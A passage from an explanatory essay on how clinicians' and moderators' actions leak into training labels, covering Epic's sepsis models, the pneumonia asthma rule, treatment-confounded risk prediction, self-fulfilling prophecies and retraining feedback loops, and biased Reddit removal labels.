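The 95% confidence interval for the lowest AUROC runs from 0.46 to 0.48, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. This is probably because the evaluation used each patient's highest score. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours, while patients without it stayed in hospital for a median of 86 hours and so had many more chances of a high score. If scores were independent random numbers, and a patient with sepsis had 15 of them while a patient without sepsis had 45, the highest of all 60 would belong to the patient with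 sepsis with probability 15/60, giving an AUROC of 0.25.

Real scores change slowly, so the effect is much smaller, but *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* found it large enough to matter. When the researchers roughly matched the observation periods of patients without sepsis to those of patients with it, the AUROC based on highest scores rose by 0.04 on American data and 0.08 on German data. Kamran and colleagues describe no such matching. A correction of that size would put Epic's model slightly above 0.5. Matching could also shrink the fall itself, since an earlier cut-off shortens the sepsis patients' observation periods even more.

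The study gives good evidence that the first model was of little use at Michigan before doctors acted, but weaker evidence about why. The model probably depends partly on clinicians' orders, given its inputs and its larger fall compared with the other model, but the full 0.15 should not be attributed to that dependence.

### Version 2, and a test that could not fail

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals train it on their own records, with Sepsis-3 as the label, and its inputs still include medication and procedures. Wong and colleagues report that 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version.

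Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in Massachusetts, from March to August 2024. They hid the scores from clinicians so that alerts could not influence their orders. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3. They then repeated Kamran's analysis, dropping scores from after the first blood culture, antibiotic or lactate order. Performance under Sepsis-3 did not fall when the cutoff was the first culture or antibiotic order.

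That result is less reassuring than it sounds because of how the study defined time zero. Under Sepsis-3, time zero was the culture order or the antibiotic order, whichever came first, and the main analysis used only scores from before then. Cutting off the scores at either order therefore removes nothing more. For the patient with cultures at 15:00 and antibiotics at 16:00, the last usable score in the main analysis already comes before 15:00.

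So the AUROC could hardly have fallen, whatever the model had learned. It could have differed slightly if, for example, a patient had an earlier culture that did not count towards the definition, or if the cut removed scores from patients without sepsis. A model that relied entirely on culture orders would have done badly in both analyses, so its AUROC would not have fallen either.

This doesn't mean the 0.89 is inflated, because time zero comes so early that the main analysis had already excluded nearly everything the model could have learned from a sepsis patient's cultures and antibiotics. The 0.89 is good evidence that version 2 can do without those two clues. It doesn't show whether the model was picking up earlier signs of clinicians' concern, such as a lactate test or an unusual number of blood tests.

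SEP-1 allows a fairer test because its time zero depends on the patient's measurements, and doctors can order cultures before it. Under SEP-1, the AUROC was 0.94 and fell slightly when the researchers cut off the data at cultures or antibiotics, which is modest evidence in the model's favour.

A lactate order is not part of the Sepsis-3 label either, so cutting at the order can remove scores. The AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, nearly as large a drop as Kamran had found. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of alerts are correct at different alarm settings, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. A model that loses useful information should normally do worse on both measures.

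The most likely explanation is that the cut changed the mix of patients, which affects the share of alerts that are correct, as in the chest-drain audit. Among 1,000 patients, 29 of whom have sepsis, a model that flags 60% of the sepsis cases and 10% of the others would produce about 17 correct alerts and 97 false ones, so 15% would be correct. Among 1,000 sicker patients, 200 of whom have sepsis, a worse model that flags 60% of the sepsis cases and 25% of the others would produce 120 correct alerts and 200 false ones, so 38% would be correct.

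The AUROC would also fall if the lactate analysis mostly kept patients ill enough for a doctor to order the test, because sepsis is harder to distinguish among sick patients. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, 10% of whom had sepsis, the model's AUROC was only 0.75 even without any cut. The fall at the lactate order could therefore reflect leakage, a harder comparison or both.

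Dutta and colleagues do not discuss this. They contrast their findings with Kamran's and report no significant degradation before clinical recognition under any of the three definitions. That conclusion doesn't fit their lactate result, which has a confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.76. Under Sepsis-3, two of the cuts showed no fall, but they could hardly have shown one. The only informative cut showed a large fall, which they do not explain.

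### A better test of version 2

Wong and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They studied 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems and compared the model's performance before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria with its performance before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. They kept patients who had no such order before meeting the criteria and used the time they met the criteria instead, so the cut did not select a sicker group the way the lactate cut may have.

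| Health system | AUROC before Sepsis-3 criteria | AUROC before the first clinician's order |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Version 2 passed the test, but version 1's performance did not hold up on the same test. This shows that the test can expose a model that depends on clinicians' orders.

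At some sites, though, the test was not very demanding because the cut made little difference to timing. For patients the model correctly flagged at Michigan, the median warning came 7.3 hours before the criteria were met and 7.1 hours before the first order. The cut made the most difference in Oregon, where the median warning time fell from 10.3 to 3.4 hours and AUROC fell the most.

The alerts were live during this study. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders can complete the Sepsis-3 label, so the model may have helped create some of the cases it was counted as predicting. Wong and colleagues note that the rate of sepsis stayed close to its earlier level, which makes a large effect unlikely. The hospitals had also used version 1 alerts before the change.

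They also had to exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores during that hour if no count is available. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The model could not give a reliable warning for them until staff had taken blood and the laboratory had processed it.

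### Early compared with what?

None of these cut-offs changes the Sepsis-3 label, so version 2 still learns from a time zero that depends on when doctors acted.

Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) report that sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from the treatment times clinicians recommend. To measure the difference, they wrote descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and asked 153 clinicians at three medical centres when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians chose a time 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.8 hours. Weissman and colleagues warn that a model that treats Sepsis-3 onset as the time to act could recommend treatment too late.

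In Dutta's study, at a setting that caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, the median warning came 3.4 hours before time zero. If the surveyed clinicians' timing applied to those patients, the median alert would arrive more than three hours after treatment should have begun. The comparison is rough because the patients were different and the two studies may have dated onset differently. The surveyed clinicians also had an easier task than a doctor on a ward, since they read a prepared description of one patient and had no other patients to look after. Seven hours is an uncertain estimate of the usual delay because it comes from only eight cases, but those cases do show that time zero can come well after many clinicians would want to act.

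Version 2 may also be better at predicting which patients will develop sepsis than when they will develop it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 31,951 hospitalisations. Its AUROC was 0.86 using each patient's highest score before sepsis, but 0.62 when every score was evaluated separately. Doctors see the scores as they arrive and can't know which will be the highest.

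### How much do doctors' actions reveal?

Antibiotics and cultures are only the most obvious signs of suspicion. The earlier example of blood counts taken at unusual hours comes from *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018), which examined 272 kinds of laboratory test among 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive about three years later, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm.

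Agniel and colleagues found that whether a doctor ordered a test was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests, after accounting for age, sex and race. Orders for most of these tests were associated with lower survival, but orders for 22 were associated with higher survival, including some tests that doctors typically order at routine check-ups. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did, partly because early-morning tests are mostly done on patients already in hospital. For white blood cell counts, already being in hospital explained some, but not all, of the link between the hour of the test and survival.

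A sepsis model can pick up these patterns even if no input explicitly records a doctor's suspicion. The models in the Berlin study received a marker for whether each measurement was present or missing. Such markers often improve predictions because they reflect what staff chose to measure, but they can also reflect the habits of a particular hospital. The models' AUROC fell from 0.84 on American test data to 0.67 in Berlin. Differences in testing habits may have contributed, though the patients and the rule for identifying suspected infection also differed.

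Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model could do with hardly any direct information about the patient's body. They used billing records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The records listed first-day charges for items such as tests, drugs and procedures, and basic facts such as the patient's age and how they had arrived. They contained no test results, vital signs or doctors' notes.

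| Outcome | AUROC from billing records | AUROC from full health records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The billing model's improvement over guessing, which would score 0.5, was between 78% and 89% of the full-record model's. The comparison favored the full-record model, which had 24 hours of data for each patient. The billing model's data stopped at midnight, so it had only half an hour of information on a patient who arrived at 23:30. The full-record figures also came from an earlier study that had tuned its models to two hospitals.

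These results show that clinicians' actions are enough to make good predictions, but the full-record model may not have relied on those actions. A very sick patient has both abnormal blood tests and a long bill, so the model might have reached similar answers from the test results. The two sets of figures also come from different patients, and none of the three outcomes was sepsis. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that a model should beat the billing figures before anyone claims that it can guide decisions about individual patients. A sepsis model would need a similar baseline, built from the orders available at the time of each prediction.

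### Can an echo of good doctors still help?

Predicting doctors' suspicion might be useful if the doctors are good and the hospital has too few of them. At night, for example, one doctor might be looking after forty patients. A model that had learned which changes in pulse, breathing and blood pressure lead experienced clinicians to order cultures could monitor all forty and flag one the doctor hasn't had time to see. It would apply what experienced clinicians already know to more patients at once, without adding to that knowledge.

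This defence only works if the model can detect those changes before anyone places an order. A model that relies on the orders will give its weakest warnings where staff are most stretched, because overworked staff place orders later. The defence is therefore stronger for version 2 than for version 1. At Michigan, version 1 was no better than guessing before the first order in Kamran's study, while version 2 had an AUROC of 0.80 in Wong's, although the two studies defined sepsis differently.

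If an understaffed hospital trains version 2 on its own records, the labels come from doctors who were already too busy, so time zero will tend to be late. The model will then learn the delay it was supposed to reduce. The hospital might do better with labels from a well-staffed one, or with expert reviews of when treatment should have started.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that models based on clinicians' actions could help managers plan staffing and judge how ill the hospital's patients are overall. In *Early Warning Systems and Timing*, Rolnick and Weissman (2019) argue that bedside alerts are less useful when they consistently arrive after a clinician has acted, and that such alerts risk causing alert fatigue, where staff start to ignore warnings because so many are unhelpful.

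There is little evidence that the alerts change care. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which version 1 did not shorten the time to antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues cite a more favourable study by Cull and colleagues, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's model. But that study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alerts made staff more aware of sepsis, staff may have started recording milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if no additional patient survived.

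## What happens when treatment changes the outcome used as the label?

Hospitals rarely make mistakes about whether a patient died, so using death as the label avoids the problems of determining when sepsis began. But treatment affects who dies. A model trained on hospital deaths predicts how patients fare under the care they usually receive, while a doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs to know how the patient would fare without it.

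### The asthma rule

The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project that compared ways of predicting death from pneumonia. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home, where care is cheaper and, for them, safer. Cooper and colleagues published the comparison in 1997, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) later explained why the project rejected its most accurate models.

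One of the methods produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule described the data correctly, even though doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

The project's neural networks were more accurate than the rules. On one data set they had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew ways to repair it. They rejected the networks because nobody could inspect them for similar patterns. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and therefore look safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned that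 asthma lowers risk, but a single weight represented this pattern and they could change it by hand.

Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's data sets, in which 1,542 of 14,199 patients (10.9%) died. Their model adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few for pairs of inputs, so a doctor can look at each one. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and it also associated asthma with lower risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to protect patients as well, and the researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care.

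The explanation is plausible, but it rests on doctors' judgement. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors thought that patients with asthma had "probably" gone straight to a hospital bed or intensive care. They also suggested that people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. These patients would keep some of the benefit of arriving early even if the hospital sent them home, so the rule may be somewhat less dangerous than it first appears, but it would still be a poor reason to withhold treatment.

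### How the ranking reverses

The death rate in the records is an average over treated and untreated patients:

observed risk = P(treated) × risk if treated + P(untreated) × risk if untreated

The following numbers are invented.

| Patients | Risk if untreated | Risk if treated | Share treated | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 30% | 4% | 95% | 5.3% |
| Without asthma | 10% | 2% | 20% | 8.4% |

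For patients with asthma, the observed risk of death is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 30% = 5.3%. For patients without asthma, it is 0.20 × 2% + 0.80 × 10% = 8.4%. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous with or without treatment, yet patients with asthma die less often because the hospital treats nearly all of them. If it treated only 20% of them, their observed risk would be 24.8%, and they would correctly rank as the higher-risk group. The ranking reverses once the hospital treats more than about 83% of them.

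Every label in this example is accurate. A developer can't solve the problem by deleting treatments, such as a chest drain or an antibiotic order, from the inputs, because the problem can arise from the patient's asthma alone, which was present before anyone acted.

Among 1,000 patients with asthma, 53 die under the existing care. If the hospital followed the model and left them all untreated, 300 would die. The model would also mislead a hospital that was short of beds, because it ranks patients without asthma as more urgent even though treatment prevents only 8 deaths per 100 of them, compared with 26 per 100 patients with asthma.

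Removing asthma from the inputs helps only a little. If one patient in ten has asthma and the model has no other information, it gives everybody the average risk of 8.1%, far below the 30% an untreated patient with asthma faces. In real records, the model could also partly infer asthma from related inputs such as wheezing, which Caruana's data included.

### Which risk does the model estimate?

For some purposes, 5.3% is the right answer. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired pneumonia model as good for health insurers but unfit for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many customers will die given the care they'll actually receive.

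van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, argue that developers should state exactly which risk a model estimates. The main options give very different answers for the patients with asthma, and they need different things from the data.

| Question | Answer in the example | What the data must provide |
|---|---|---|
| What is the risk under usual care? | 5.3% | Outcomes for treated and untreated patients, from a hospital that treats people much as the model's future users will |
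| What is the risk if nobody treats the patient? | 30% | Untreated patients whom the developer can fairly compare with the treated ones |
| What is the risk under a stated treatment? | 4% | Patients who had that treatment and whom the developer can fairly compare with the rest |

A model trained in the ordinary way on hospital records estimates a patient's risk under usual care. That estimate stops being accurate if doctors change whom they treat, which is what a model meant to guide treatment is supposed to make them do. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, say that a doctor and patient would ideally know the risk both with and without the treatment they are considering. The difference between the two risks is the effect of treatment. Sometimes knowing one of the risks is enough, because a patient whose untreated risk is very low may not need treatment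 however well it works.

The QRISK3 model estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. British doctors use it when deciding whether to prescribe statins (drugs that lower cholesterol). Its developers used data from people who were not taking statins at the start, but ignored any statins those people started later. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, use the title phrase to mean treatment that begins after the prediction and before the outcome. They point out that doctors who offer treatment to people at high risk implicitly assume the model's estimate is the risk without treatment.

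The error can change who is offered treatment. Suppose a group has an untreated risk of 11%, statins cut it by a quarter to 8.25%, and 60% of the group start taking them soon after the prediction. The observed risk is 0.6 × 8.25% + 0.4 × 11% = 9.35%. If doctors rely on this figure and offer statins only when risk is above 10%, they won't offer them to similar patients, whose risk looks low because many of the group took statins.

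Which risk to estimate depends on the decision. For patients waiting for a liver transplant, a hospital may want to know the risk of dying before a transplant becomes available. Van Geloven and colleagues (2020) warn that analysts overestimate deaths on the waiting list if they treat patients who get a transplant as if they had dropped out of the study. That method is suited to estimating what would happen if transplants didn't exist.

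### Why records of untreated patients can mislead

Looking only at untreated patients can give a developer the wrong estimate of untreated risk, because doctors had reasons for leaving those patients untreated. In the asthma example, the hospital leaves 50 of every 1,000 patients untreated. If it chose those who looked least ill, perhaps five of the 50 would die. The untreated risk in the records would then be 10%, even if 300 of the 1,000 (30%) would have died without treatment.

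A developer can correct for this by comparing treated and untreated patients who were equally ill, provided the records contain enough of the factors that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome. This assumption is called no unmeasured confounding. If the doctors went by how ill a patient looked and nobody wrote it down, adjusting for the recorded variables can't be relied on to remove the error. The records alone can't show whether the assumption holds, because any missing factor is not in them.

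Estimating the untreated risk also requires two other assumptions that van Geloven and colleagues list. Positivity means that every relevant kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. If the hospital treated every patient with asthma, its records would contain no information about what happens to them without treatment. Consistency means that patients who go untreated in the records have the same risk as they would if the treatment were unavailable. This assumption could fail if patients behaved differently because they knew treatment was unavailable.

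In *Counterfactual prediction is not only for causal inference*, Dickerman and Hernán (2020) call this kind of estimate counterfactual prediction, also known as prediction under interventions. Van Geloven and colleagues (2025) cite them on the need to know when patients started and stopped treatment. For treatments that begin later, the developer usually also needs repeated measurements, since doctors respond to changes in a patient's condition.

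The same paper shows how easily a model's output can be mistaken for an answer to such a question. PREDICT, a model built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates a person's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. One of its inputs is whether the person takes blood pressure medication. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medication, the estimated risk is 15%. If a doctor changes only the medication input to "no", the estimate falls to 11%.

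This doesn't mean she should stop taking the medication. People who take it often had high blood pressure diagnosed earlier, which raises their risk and is not an input to the model. A new model trained only on people who don't take the medication would again estimate her risk at about 11%, because those people are healthier in ways the model's inputs don't capture.

Researchers also make this mistake in intensive care. In extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that built models to predict outcomes for ECMO patients. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, although the main stated aim of 11 was to help decide which new patients should start it. Random assignment avoids the problem because chance, rather than a doctor's judgement, decides who gets the treatment.

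### A model can do harm and keep its score

In the examples so far, the treatment decisions came before the model. Once a hospital uses a model to choose treatments, the model affects the outcomes later used to judge it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) that such a model can harm patients while its AUROC stays the same or rises. The 2025 version in the journal *Patterns* keeps the main results.

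In their hypothetical example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, to relieve symptoms and perhaps extend life. Because radiotherapy has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for patients likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that uses the tumour's growth rate to predict six-month survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones do, so the centre now treats only the patients radiotherapy didn't help.

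Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 60 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. If a model's only input is whether the tumour is slow-growing or fast-growing, its AUROC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of those who died who had fast-growing ones. When the fast-growing group receives radiotherapy, both shares are 60/100, so the AUROC is 0.60. When that group doesn't receive it, twenty more patients die, the shares become 60/80 and 80/120, and the model appears to improve because its AUROC rises to 0.71.

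The reverse can also happen. Suppose a hospital starts giving an effective preventive drug to patients whom a model identifies as at high risk of a heart attack. The drug lowers their risk toward everyone else's, so the model becomes worse at distinguishing the two groups.

| Change in treatment | Group with unchanged care | Group with changed care | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with fast-growing tumours lose radiotherapy | 60 of 100 survive | Survivors fall from 40 to 20 of 100 | Rises from 0.60 to 0.71 |
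| High-risk patients gain a preventive drug | 10 of 100 have a heart attack | Heart attacks fall from 40 to 20 of 100 | Falls from 0.70 to 0.60 |

A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would keep the harmful policy and might abandon the useful one. Even under the same kind of policy, a rise in AUROC can be good or bad. If the cancer centre had previously treated nobody and radiotherapy helped everyone, giving it to patients with slow-growing tumours would also raise the AUROC, but by improving their outcomes.

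The proof covers a simple case in which the model has one yes-or-no input and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals rarely treat patients so uniformly. In numerical experiments within this setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in AUROC without extreme treatment effects. The experiments used simulated patients, so they don't show how often this happens in practice.

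The asthma case falls outside the proof because the hospital already treated patients with and without asthma differently, and it would probably turn out differently too. If half the patients in the earlier example had asthma, a model using only asthma would have an AUROC of 0.56. If the hospital then left all the patients with asthma untreated and changed nothing else, 30% of them would die, and the AUROC would fall to 0.33. Routine monitoring could detect that mistake, though only after patients had died. It would miss the mistake at the cancer centre, because withdrawing radiotherapy makes the model's pessimistic predictions come true.

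### What stable calibration implies

AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the rate at which the event occurs. For example, if a model is well calibrated, 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the event.

van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no group's risk. Their proof follows from the formula for observed risk. When the share of patients who get treated changes, and nothing else does, each group's risk changes by:

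change in observed risk = change in share treated × (risk if treated − risk if untreated)

A model that was well calibrated before deployment stays well calibrated only if changes in treatment after deployment don't affect the outcome rate in any group. This means that doctors either treat the same patients as before or change treatment only for patients whose outcomes don't depend on it.

At the cancer centre, the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive. After they lost radiotherapy, only 20% did. A calibration check would show this change, which AUROC did not show. It would also show an error of 20 percentage points for the successful heart-attack model, which predicted a risk of 40% for patients whose risk is now 20%. Because the same size of error can mean harm or benefit, the hospital has to check whether patients did better or worse than predicted.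 Even then, the difference may be due to something else that changed at the same time, such as the staff or the mix of patients.

The result also doesn't apply to every model. A model with many inputs can give the same score to different kinds of patient. If using the model lowers the risk to 10% for half the patients with a predicted risk of 20% and raises it to 30% for the other half, the average is still 20% and the model still looks perfectly calibrated. Stable calibration is also a fault only in a model meant to change treatment. A hospital that uses predictions to plan staffing wants them to remain correct.

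The version in *Patterns* criticises American and European regulators for focusing on predictive performance when they recommend monitoring models in use. It calls instead for evidence about patients' outcomes, preferably from trials that randomly assign some caregivers to use the model and others to work without it.

### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

When a model's accuracy falls, the usual advice is to retrain it on recent data. But if the model has been changing treatment, the recent data contain outcomes it helped to produce. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described the danger in the title of a 2019 paper, *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...*

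*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns when patients with sepsis are about to develop dangerously low blood pressure. Staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure often doesn't fall. The warnings then look like false alarms, even though they prompted the treatment that prevented the fall.

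Suppose patients with a certain pattern of vital signs have a 40% risk without early treatment and a 10% risk with it. Before the hospital has a model, none of them get early treatment, so the first model correctly learns a risk of 40%. The hospital sets the alarm to sound above 25%, and staff give early treatment to 90% of the patients it flags. The observed risk falls to 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%.

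A model retrained on these records predicts a risk of 13%, so the alarm no longer sounds for these patients. If staff had been relying on the alarm, they stop treating these patients early, and the risk returns to 40%. Retraining again would restore the alarm, but patients would go without a warning while the new data was being collected. The retrained model makes the same mistake as the asthma rule, except that the earlier model prompted the treatment that made the patients look safe.

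When a hospital withholds treatment, by contrast, retraining reinforces the original decision. In another hypothetical example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance is below 10%, so these patients don't get it, and they die. When the developers retrain the model, its prediction falls to 0%. If ECMO improved enough in the meantime to save some of these patients, the hospital's records would not show it.

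Vaid and colleagues (2023) estimated how much damage retraining can do. They simulated the use of models that predict death or acute kidney injury during the first five days in intensive care, using data from 130,000 admissions to two health systems. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes three scenarios:

- When the researchers put a mortality model into use and retrained it once, it lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom a model correctly clears.
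- When they created a mortality model after a kidney-injury model had already been in use, it lost 8% to 15%.
- When both models were in use at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

According to HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting*, the researchers measured the losses in specificity while holding sensitivity, the share of patients with the outcome whom a model flags, at 90%. The retrained model could still flag nine in ten of the patients who would die, but it raised more false alarms about those who would survive. The second scenario also shows that one model can cause this problem in the training data of another. If warnings about kidney injury save lives, the records used to train a later mortality model will show fewer deaths among patients with failing kidneys.

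These losses are simulated, so their size depends on assumptions about how often staff respond to a warning and how well the treatment works. If doctors ignore a model, it doesn't change outcomes. Real hospitals may also retrain less often than in the simulation. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a 2025 systematic review, suggests that many models in clinical use have no strategy for updating.

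Epic's second sepsis model may be a real example of this problem, because the records that hospitals train it on may include patients whose care was influenced by the first version's alerts. Any effect is probably small, because there is little evidence that those alerts changed care.

In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems record which patients predictions have affected. Without this record, a developer can't tell a patient who was never in danger from one who was saved because of a warning. The record at least lets the developer separate patients whose doctors received a warning from the rest. Estimating what would have happened without the warning still requires assuming no unmeasured confounding, because doctors decide which warnings to act on, possibly for unrecorded reasons.

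## What do moderators' flags and removals teach a classifier?

Online platforms receive more posts than their moderators can read, so many use classifiers to find the ones that break the rules. The easiest training labels to get come from the moderators' past work. Posts they removed are labeled "violating", and posts that are still up are labeled "acceptable". The condition, C, is that a post breaks a rule, and the intervention, A, is a flag or a removal. The label, Y, records only whether the post was removed.

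Much of the public evidence comes from Reddit, a site of thousands of communities called subreddits, where volunteer moderators enforce each community's own rules.

### From a report to a label

A Reddit comment typically becomes a training example like this:

1. A user posts the comment, and other users can see it immediately.
2. Somebody reports it, or software flags it, or neither happens.
3. If there is a flag, a moderator may look at the comment.
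4. The moderator removes it or leaves it up.
5. Hours or days later, someone building a data set checks whether the comment is still there and labels it accordingly.

The last step gives the same label to comments that a moderator read and approved and comments that no moderator ever saw. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, note that moderators often review content only after someone has flagged it, so the label depends partly on whether anyone flagged the comment. It also depends on moderators' workload. In their data, subreddits with more moderators per comment had fewer violations still online.

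Moderators' labels also depend on local rules. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (Ye, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of medical advice, which r/askdocs allows and r/bodyweightfitness forbids. The same comment can therefore be "acceptable" in one subreddit and "violating" in the other.

Finally, the label depends on which moderator reviewed the comment, because teams rarely have time for a second opinion. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which moderators reviewed old comments from large discussion subreddits. Pairs of moderators disagreed on 13% of comments in one study and 23% in the other. Their judgements differed from what had actually happened to the comments in 26% and 28% of cases. Those rates may be higher partly because some comments had stayed up without any moderator seeing them.

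### The violations nobody saw

Removal records suffer from selective labels, like the bail records mentioned at the start. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) points out that the defendants whom judges release are not a random sample. Moderation data have the further problem that missing outcomes are labeled "acceptable", whereas court records leave the outcome blank for a defendant who stayed in jail.

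Suppose users write 1,000 posts and 100 of them break the rules. Users or software flag 40 of the 100, and moderators remove 36. The other 64 violations are labeled acceptable in the data because moderators never reviewed 60 of them and left the other four up after review. For simplicity, assume that moderators never remove a harmless post.

Now compare two classifiers on these labels. One finds every violation and nothing else, and the other marks exactly the posts that moderators removed.

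| | Finds every violation | Copies the moderators |
|---|---|---|
| Posts marked | 100 | 36 |
| Alarms that look correct according to the labels | 36% | 100% |
| Violations really found | 100 of 100 | 36 of 100 |

Judged against the labels, the perfect detector appears to raise 64 false alarms. A developer who compares it with the copy on held-out data will pick the copy, because the evaluation data come from the same decision system that the developer hopes to improve (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*).

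A model trained to predict a decision can be quite different from one trained to predict the outcome the decision was about. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm to predict what judges would decide instead of how defendants would behave. Their results suggested that judges were treating noise as useful information, in which case a model built to reproduce their decisions would respond to the noise too.

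### When flags follow dialect, topic or author

The missing violations would do less damage if they were a random selection. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* defines a propensity score, e(x), as the chance that a true positive with features x gets a positive label. If moderators never remove harmless posts, then:

chance of a "violating" label = e(x) × chance that the post breaks a rule

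In the count above, e averages 0.36. If e were 0.36 for every kind of post, the classifier's scores would be too low, but it would still rank posts correctly, as with the clerk's random errors. The ranking can go wrong when e varies with something in the classifier's input.

Suppose the 1,000 posts come equally from speakers of two dialects, who break the rules equally often, but users report dialect A far more.

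| | Posts | Violations | Removed | Labelled "violating" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect A | 500 | 50 | 30 | 6% |
| Dialect B | 500 | 50 | 6 | 1.2% |

The classifier learns that a post in dialect A is five times as likely to be a violation. The ranking can then reverse, as it did for treated and untreated patients. A doubtful post in dialect A, with a 30% chance of breaking a rule, gets a "violating" label 18% of the time (0.6 × 30%), while a blatant one in dialect B, with a 90% chance, gets it about 11% of the time (0.12 × 90%). Real moderators also remove some harmless posts, probably more often from the group whose posts they see more of.

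The same thing happens if users report one political topic more than another, or if moderators check newcomers more closely than regular members. Giving the classifier more information can make it worse, because it can learn a difference in e only if it can tell the groups apart. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* questions the common view that extra inputs never hurt a risk model. However, a developer can't simply remove dialect from text.

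The developer also can't always correct for e by giving more weight to the kinds of violation that moderators rarely catch. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that such corrections rely on positivity, just as estimates of untreated risk do. If nobody ever reports a certain coded insult, the data contain no example of it labelled "violating", so there is nothing to give more weight to. Moderators may also use information that isn't available to the classifier, such as what the user posted last week. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies decision-makers with this kind of extra information, and its results for that case only narrow down how well an algorithm would do, without fixing a single value.

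### What Reddit's removals contain

Ye and colleagues collected 1.8 million comments from 56 subreddits in English, German, Spanish and French, then checked which ones moderators had removed. Moderators had removed 1.84% of the comments overall, but the rate ranged from zero in some subreddits to 21.7% in another.

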